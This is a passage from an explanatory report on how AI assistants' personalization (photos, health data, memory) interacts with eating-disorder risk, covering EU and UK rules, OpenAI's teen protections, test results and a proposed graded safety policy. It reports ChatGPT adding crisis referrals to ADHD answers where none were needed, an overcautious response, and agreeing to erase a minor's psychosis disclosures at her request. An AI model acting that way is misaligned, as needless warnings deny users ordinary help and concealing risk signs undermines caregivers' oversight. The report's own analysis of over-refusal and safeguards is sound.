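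On 14 July 2025, the European Commission also finalized guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28(1) of the DSA, according to Freshfields' *The European Commission Finalises Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025). The guidelines recommend safeguards for chatbots built into online platforms. They also recommend that platforms turn off, by default, filters associated with harm to minors' body image, which is one of the few official measures aimed at altered images of the user. The guidelines themselves are not binding, and they apply to platforms rather than to every app that can edit a photo.

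### Which rules would catch a personal image or plan

Suppose an adult with an eating disorder uploads a photo of herself, asks a general-purpose AI assistant to make her look thinner in it, and then asks for a plan to look like the picture by July. Most of the rules above don't apply, because nobody is advertising to her, selling her an investment or claiming to treat her. The table shows what would happen if lawmakers used the same conditions to regulate an AI system's answers.

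| Trigger | Current example | Altered photo | Diet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of sensitive data | DSA, Article 26(3) | Uncertain | Yes, if it uses her diagnosis; uncertain if it uses only her goal |
| Apparent suitability for the person | EU rules on personal recommendations | Only if the assistant recommends that body as a goal | Yes |
| Known minor | DSA, Article 28(2) | No | No |
| Purpose of the product | FDA rules on medical software | No | Probably not |
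| Harmful exploitation of a vulnerability | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Apparent suitability is the best of these triggers for the plan. It depends on the answer, so it applies whether the information came from memory or a single message, and even when the user asked for the advice. But it would also cover a training plan for a healthy runner. A financial firm can afford to assess suitability because it makes relatively few recommendations and usually earns money from its clients. A chatbot may write millions of plans a day, and most people who ask for one are in no danger.

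The altered photo is harder to bring under these rules. EU law does not automatically treat a photo as sensitive data, even if it shows a person's whole body, and a picture isn't obviously a recommendation. An age rule would protect the user if she were 15 and the company knew it, but not if she were 19. An image made from the user's own body is about as personal as content can be, but the existing rules don't cover it because lawmakers designed them for companies that choose what to show people, or for advisers who tell people what to do, and here the user decided both what to see and what to do.

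A rule based on a product's purpose is easy for companies to follow, since they know what they built the product for. But it puts the heaviest duties on chatbots designed for patients, even though patients are most likely to use the chatbots with the lightest duties.

### Evidence that the older rules work

There is little direct evidence that any of these rules reduced harm. For advertising, the closest test is *The DSA's Blind Spot*, an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok by Solarova, Mosnar and colleagues (2026). They found that minors still received commercial content through the platform's targeted recommendations. The law's narrow definition of an advertisement leaves out influencer marketing and other promotional posts with the same function. Solarova and colleagues argue for a broader definition.

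The audit covered only one platform and measured what minors were shown, not how it affected them. Still, it illustrates how a rule can fail when it depends on the form of the content. A girl who no longer gets a profiled advertisement for a diet product may see an influencer recommend the same product because her feed is tailored to what holds her attention.

Many consumers don't know which rules protect them when they use AI for financial advice. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026, only 40% recognized that they would have no formal route to compensation or redress after following investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. A smaller survey in July covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that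 financial information from AI was regulated.

The disclaimers the FCA has requested might correct this belief, but they may not change what people do. Participants in Matz and colleagues' experiments still preferred advertisements suited to their personality after learning that an AI had written them for that purpose. Disclaimers also don't make the advice more suitable. Targeted support sets a standard for the advice, but it is too new to tell whether it has improved people's pensions and investments.

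## Designing safety policies that scale with personalization

Older laws rarely cover a diet plan or an altered photo that a user asked for, so users' protection depends largely on the rules AI companies write for themselves. Those rules have become more detailed since late 2025, mostly for teenagers.

### What the companies' own rules cover

OpenAI prohibits anyone from using its products to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the root rules at the top. System rules come next, and OpenAI may vary them by the user's age. Developers' instructions rank below these, followed by users' instructions and finally guidelines, which a model may set aside based on context alone, including the user's history.

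In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI promises that personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level. If the models followed this, a user's stored wish to be thinner could not lead them to give an answer that a higher-level rule forbids. But the promise does not make any rule stricter when an answer uses more of the user's information. It also does not cover guidelines, the level where OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the document.

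*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023), published before assistants with memory were common, proposes three tiers of restrictions and requirements, in which users adapt a model to themselves only within limits that governments and companies set. Fixed limits suit requests that a model should refuse from anyone. They work less well for weight-loss advice, because a limit strict enough to protect someone with anorexia would also deny help to a man whose doctor has told him to lose weight.

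OpenAI sets stricter rules for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. It also describes safeguards that make the model take extra care with self-harm, body image and disordered eating. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it intends to treat them as a teenager. According to Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*, the model should also avoid giving advice that helps teenagers hide risky behaviour.

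OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers other companies written policies that a safety model can use to screen messages, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors". *Teen Safety Plugins*, a set of tests from the AI-testing company Promptfoo, has a category with almost the same name, which shows what such a policy might forbid and allow. A model fails if it shames or ranks teenagers' bodies, but it may discuss balanced nutrition, recovery and training for organized sport.

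OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) brought many of these protections together in August. ChatGPT reminds teenagers to be careful before they upload sensitive images, and OpenAI said it would start notifying parents about signs of an eating disorder. Parents can also manage saved memories, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. But parental controls work only if both teenager and parent opt in, according to Fortune (2026).

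Teenagers can still receive highly personalized answers. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes a Health feature, on by default for eligible American teenagers, that can connect to Apple Health and medical records. The teenager has to sign in to a provider and give permission, and a linked parent can turn the feature off. These announcements base stricter content rules on age, not on how much an answer draws on a photo, a medical record or memory. The image reminder comes closest, but it warns the teenager about privacy and does not limit what the model may do with the picture.

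Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* policy bans posts that promote eating disorders but lets people discuss them to find support. It covers what users share with each other, which is a different problem from what a chatbot writes for a single user. Google's stated aim that Gemini avoid proactive assumptions about health is closer to a rule about personalization, because it limits what the assistant infers about a user.

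### How the teen protections performed

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the teen version launched. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rates the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s, although it found many of the answers good. In one sequence about a girl's eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to set a restrictive target or help hide symptoms, and repeatedly advised her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

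The testers were more critical of the protections around the answers. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that ChatGPT should respond to 201 of the mental health prompts with a referral to a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource. It did so in 77% of these cases before the launch and 74% after. For eating disorder prompts, the share rose from 78% to 83%. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not explain these differences.

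More than a dozen new accounts linked to parents produced no alerts, even after explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations. But testers had sent hundreds of prompts from the older accounts, so there were more chances to trigger an alert. OpenAI also said that alerts only work about three hours after accounts are linked, and only some of the new accounts had been linked that long. If the inference is right, parents are least likely to be alerted when a teenager discloses a crisis for the first time.

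The testers also opened accounts registered to 19-year-olds and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT personalized its replies by acknowledging this age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version and kept the adult safeguards.

### A graded policy

A company could make its checks stricter as answers use more of the user's information. The table illustrates this policy, which no company has adopted and no study has tested.

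| What the answer uses | Permitted help | Required check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | General information about food, exercise and health | Does the answer avoid rigid rules, moral language about food and undue emphasis on weight? | Leave out the risky part and say where to find help |
| Details in the prompt | Suggestions that fit the user's routine, tastes and stated needs | Does the conversation contain warning signs? Is the goal itself reasonable? | Help with the safe part and ask about the goal |
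| A photo or health data | Photo edits that leave the body's shape alone; help following a clinician's plan | Would the output reshape or rate the user's body, or set a target for it? Do the data contain a warning? | Offer another edit, or help preparing questions for a clinician |
| Lasting memory | Help that uses practical preferences and precautions the user has asked for | Is each memory still true and relevant? Is it serving as an excuse? Do past requests form a worrying pattern? | Answer without the memory, or ask whether it still applies |

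The checks accumulate, so an answer that uses memory must also pass the first three. The first check comes from Wang and colleagues, who warn that those habits can make even people without a diagnosis more vulnerable. The AI refuses some requests at every level, such as those for self-harm methods or ways to hide an eating disorder.

Two adjustments keep the levels from depending only on how the system got its information. A diagnosis typed into the prompt counts as health data because it is as sensitive as one in a medical record. An answer that only seems personal also counts as personalized.

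### One diet request and one photo edit

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight before July. If the assistant has no information about her, it gives general advice without asking her any questions.

Now suppose she adds that she has little time to cook, feels large beside her friends and wants a strict plan. The assistant can suggest quick meals to help with her lack of time. But the comparison with her friends and the wish for a strict plan are possible warning signs, so the assistant sets no target and asks why she wants to change now.

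If a user connects a medical record that shows treatment for anorexia, the assistant stops helping her with weight loss and offers to help her keep to regular meals or prepare for an appointment. If another user's record shows that his doctor recommended losing weight to control diabetes, the same check of medical records allows the assistant to give him more help than it would without the record, such as fitting the doctor's plan around his night shifts.

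With memory, the assistant might find that the first user wrote in March that she wanted to be thinner and has since asked three times for a stricter plan. Under the policy, the old goal does not justify a new plan. The repeated requests are a warning sign that no single conversation would reveal, so the assistant should offer less help with weight loss and more help finding support.

A request to look thinner in a photo starts at the third level, because the output has to use her body. The edit would change her body's shape, so the assistant offers to adjust the light or replace the background instead. This is strict for an adult who only wants a flattering holiday picture, and the students in Niu's experiment felt better after seeing improved versions of their faces, so a company could reasonably allow small edits for adults who show no warning signs. It should still refuse to present the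 edited body as a goal for July, and it would need a record of earlier edits to notice when a user keeps asking for a thinner version.

### Why most flags are wrong

Several of these checks depend on recognizing vulnerable users. Suppose 3% of users have an eating disorder, and software tries to flag them. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the users who have a disorder. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of other users unflagged.

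Among 1,000 users, 30 are ill, and the software flags 24 of them and misses 6. It also flags 97 of the 970 who are well:

share of flagged users who are ill = 24 ÷ (24 + 97) ≈ 20%

Only about one in five flagged users is ill, even though the software classifies most people correctly. Healthy users far outnumber ill ones, so even a low error rate among them produces most of the flags.

The company could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone. If the software then flagged half of the ill users and 1% of the others, it would flag 15 ill users and about 10 others. About 60% of flags would be correct, but the software would miss 15 ill users instead of 6.

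A provider could also run the screening software only on requests where illness is more common among the people asking. If 20% of the people who ask for very strict diets have an eating disorder, the original settings would flag 160 ill users and 80 who are not ill out of every 1,000 who ask, so two-thirds of the flags would be right. This is a good reason to consider the request and the user together.

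Whether these errors are acceptable depends on what the system does after it flags a user. In the first example, the software flags about four healthy users for every ill one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps an ill user more than four times as much as it harms a healthy one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal does an ill user 10 units of good and a healthy user 4 units of harm. The good is only 2.5 times the harm, so refusing does more harm than good overall. If a gentler answer does the ill user only 6 units of good but the healthy user 1 unit of harm, the good is six times the harm, and the gentler answer is the better policy.

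A refusal may also help the ill user less than assumed in this example, because she can ask another chatbot. A gentler answer keeps her in the conversation. Savannah Erwin, a psychologist interviewed by Winecoff and Klyman, described how clinicians avoid arguing with an eating disorder's logic. If a patient asks why she has to eat so much, they may respond to her uncertainty about nourishing herself instead of debating the amount. A healthy user who got this kind of reply by mistake might find it odd, but could repeat the question.

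If content could kill someone, a model should refuse to produce it without waiting for a flag, because the benefit of refusing is so large that the ratio hardly matters.

### Personalization, vulnerability or both

A policy that restricted answers based only on how personalized they are would not need software to guess who is ill. If all 1,000 users in the example asked for personalized plans, it would restrict answers to all 30 who are ill, but also to the 970 who are not. It would not restrict generic advice that is dangerous for the person reading it, as Tessa's was. Users would also get less help the more they disclosed, so they would learn to leave out the facts that make answers safer.

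A policy that restricted answers based only on detected vulnerability would affect 121 users and miss 6 who are ill. People who hide their illness, or do not believe they have one, are probably overrepresented among those 6 because they give the software the least to detect.

Combining the two seems best. The degree of personalization would determine how carefully the assistant checks a request, and signs of vulnerability would determine how it answers. Everyone who asked for a diet plan based on their own body might get a short question about their goal, while a user with warning signs would get different help. If the question led 2 of the 6 missed users to reveal a problem, the policy would reach 26 of the 30. Most other users would answer one unnecessary question.

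ChatGPT seems to have become less likely to ask questions when a teenager's prompt warrants a crisis resource. Before the teen version launched, almost all of its answers to such prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. In Common Sense Media's later tests, only 13% did. The answers had also become about half as long, which may make them easier for a distressed teenager to read. But an assistant that doesn't ask questions has to guess the user's situation from what they volunteer.

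### The private data that protection needs

Detecting an eating disorder means examining what people write about food and their bodies. Flagging someone creates a sensitive record that they never provided and that may be wrong. The system might then bring that record into unrelated answers.

An assistant can do much of its safety checking without keeping a permanent record. It can detect warning signs within a conversation, adjust its answers and store nothing afterwards. If it does need to remember something, it can store an instruction to avoid weight targets rather than a note that the user may have an eating disorder. This protects privacy, but the assistant then can't detect a pattern that develops over months. A company would have to decide how much privacy to give up to detect such patterns.

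Users could also set the instruction themselves. Someone in recovery could turn off weight-loss advice and edits to images of her body without telling the company why. People would do this for many reasons, so the setting would reveal much less than a diagnosis. It would not help people who see no problem with their goal, but it would cost little to build and would rarely restrict anyone who did not want it.

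A company that stores data to protect a user should not use it for anything else. Common Sense Media found personalized advertising switched on by default in new teen accounts, although its testers saw no advertisements and OpenAI says it does not currently show any to teenagers. A user who learned that a flag for an eating disorder could influence the advertisements she sees would have good reason to hide her symptoms.

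### Controls over memory

Memory controls are most useful when a user's goals change. A company could let goals about weight or appearance expire after a few weeks unless the user renews them, and ask before using an old one. Food allergies and other lasting facts could stay in memory. Expiry would help people who never open the settings page. It would also avoid relying on later corrections, which only slightly reduced the influence of old claims in Mao and colleagues' tests.

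Users should also be able to see and delete everything an assistant has stored about them. A settings page that shows only some of the memories gives them false confidence. Deleting a memory should also delete any summaries and inferences drawn from it, or a goal the user deleted may return in different words.

Deletion requests are harder to handle when the memory suggests that a user may be at risk. One tester, using a 13-year-old's account, described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget them. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. Common Sense Media argues that this broke OpenAI's rule against helping minors hide symptoms from caregivers, and that companies should treat requests to forget such disclosures as safety events.

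That is reasonable for a child in immediate danger, but it would be a bad general rule. An adult should be able to delete a diagnosis, and a chatbot should not treat someone differently at 30 because they were ill at 15. For minors, a company could stop using the disclosure in ordinary answers and keep a separate safety record for a short time. It should tell minors this in advance, even though some will then disclose less.

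### Other costs to users

Even a mild policy would take some useful help away from healthy people. A healthy adult who wants a firm weight target would have to answer questions first or look elsewhere. Supporters can reply that most requests about food would pass the checks, and that users with a clinician's plan would get more help. But specialists disagree about what to restrict, and those Winecoff and Klyman interviewed differed on whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm.

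Overly strict rules can also hurt people who are ill. Winecoff and Klyman cite research on users whose posts about eating disorders were removed from social media platforms. Some of those posts were meant to support recovery, and users described losing autonomy and a sense of community. Wang and colleagues argue that refusing questions about food or appearance can make ordinary concerns seem like symptoms.

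Visibly treating flagged users differently risks stigmatizing them. A sudden warning can imply a judgement about the user, as a targeted advertisement can, and four out of five flagged users in the example would have no eating disorder. Asking everyone the same question at a given level avoids singling anyone out. When the assistant changes its answer, it can give the safer advice without suggesting a diagnosis.

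A safety policy should also avoid offering help that users don't need. ChatGPT suggested a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although experts thought none of the questions called for one. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who constantly see such suggestions will stop reading them before they need one.

The policy could also protect some groups better than others, because software that detects illness may rely on the stereotype of a thin White woman. An overall sensitivity of 80% could mean 90% for three-quarters of vulnerable users and only 50% for the rest, so companies should publish error rates by body size, gender and race. Checking every user's requests and the model's answers would reduce the gap, because these checks don't depend on first identifying who is ill. Some of the gap would remain if the model applied looser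 standards to the same request from a heavier user.

Some users will withhold information or lie, and strict rules may encourage this. When Instagram restricted searches for some hashtags about eating disorders, people changed the spellings. Research cited by Winecoff and Klyman found that those who adopted the new spellings engaged with the harmful content more and endorsed it more. The policy's best protection is for the assistant, by default, not to write a plan that would be dangerous for many of the people likely to ask for it, even if the user has said nothing worrying.

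A safe default has limits too. Erwin pointed out that a teenager could pose as a parent and ask which signs of an eating disorder to look for, then avoid showing them. A worried parent might ask the same question, and refusing to answer could delay a child's treatment. The assistant can emphasize how to start a conversation and get help, but it cannot reliably identify who is asking.

### Testing the policy

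General safety tests can miss most of these failures. Winecoff and Klyman note that the first version of a widely known benchmark from the industry group MLCommons covered eating disorders only as intentional self-harm and explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image. A model could score well on this benchmark and still give a patient a harmful diet plan.

Wang and colleagues describe two more suitable tests. The company mpathic developed one of them, MPACT-ED, with clinicians. It consists of clinician-written conversations that range from mild symptoms to explicit disordered eating and highly vulnerable users. Human evaluators judge whether the model detects the risk, correctly assesses its severity and responds appropriately. Each conversation has several turns, so the test can include signs that emerge gradually.

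KORA tests the safety of AI systems for children across eight risk categories and three age groups. It also varies the child's motivation and how the conversation unfolds. It could show whether a model treats a 13-year-old differently from a 17-year-old, a difference Common Sense Media could not detect in ChatGPT. Because it covers many risks, KORA is probably less sensitive than MPACT-ED to the subtler signs of an eating disorder.

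As Wang and colleagues describe them, neither test varies the degree of personalization. Researchers could adapt MPACT-ED by running each conversation with no added information, with a photo, with a health record and with a set of memories. The added information would contain a warning, an apparent excuse or both. The test should also include healthy users, so that a model can't score well by refusing everyone.

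The scoring could follow Wang and colleagues, who judged answers by their likely effect on a vulnerable user and gave no credit for a disclaimer attached to harmful advice. A good score would show only that the answers met clinicians' standards. To find out whether a check helps people, a company could randomly assign it to some of the adult users who agree to take part, then compare how the groups felt about their bodies and what they did over the following months. It should give both groups the strongest existing safeguards and test only an addition, such as the question about the user's goal, so that nobody loses protection.
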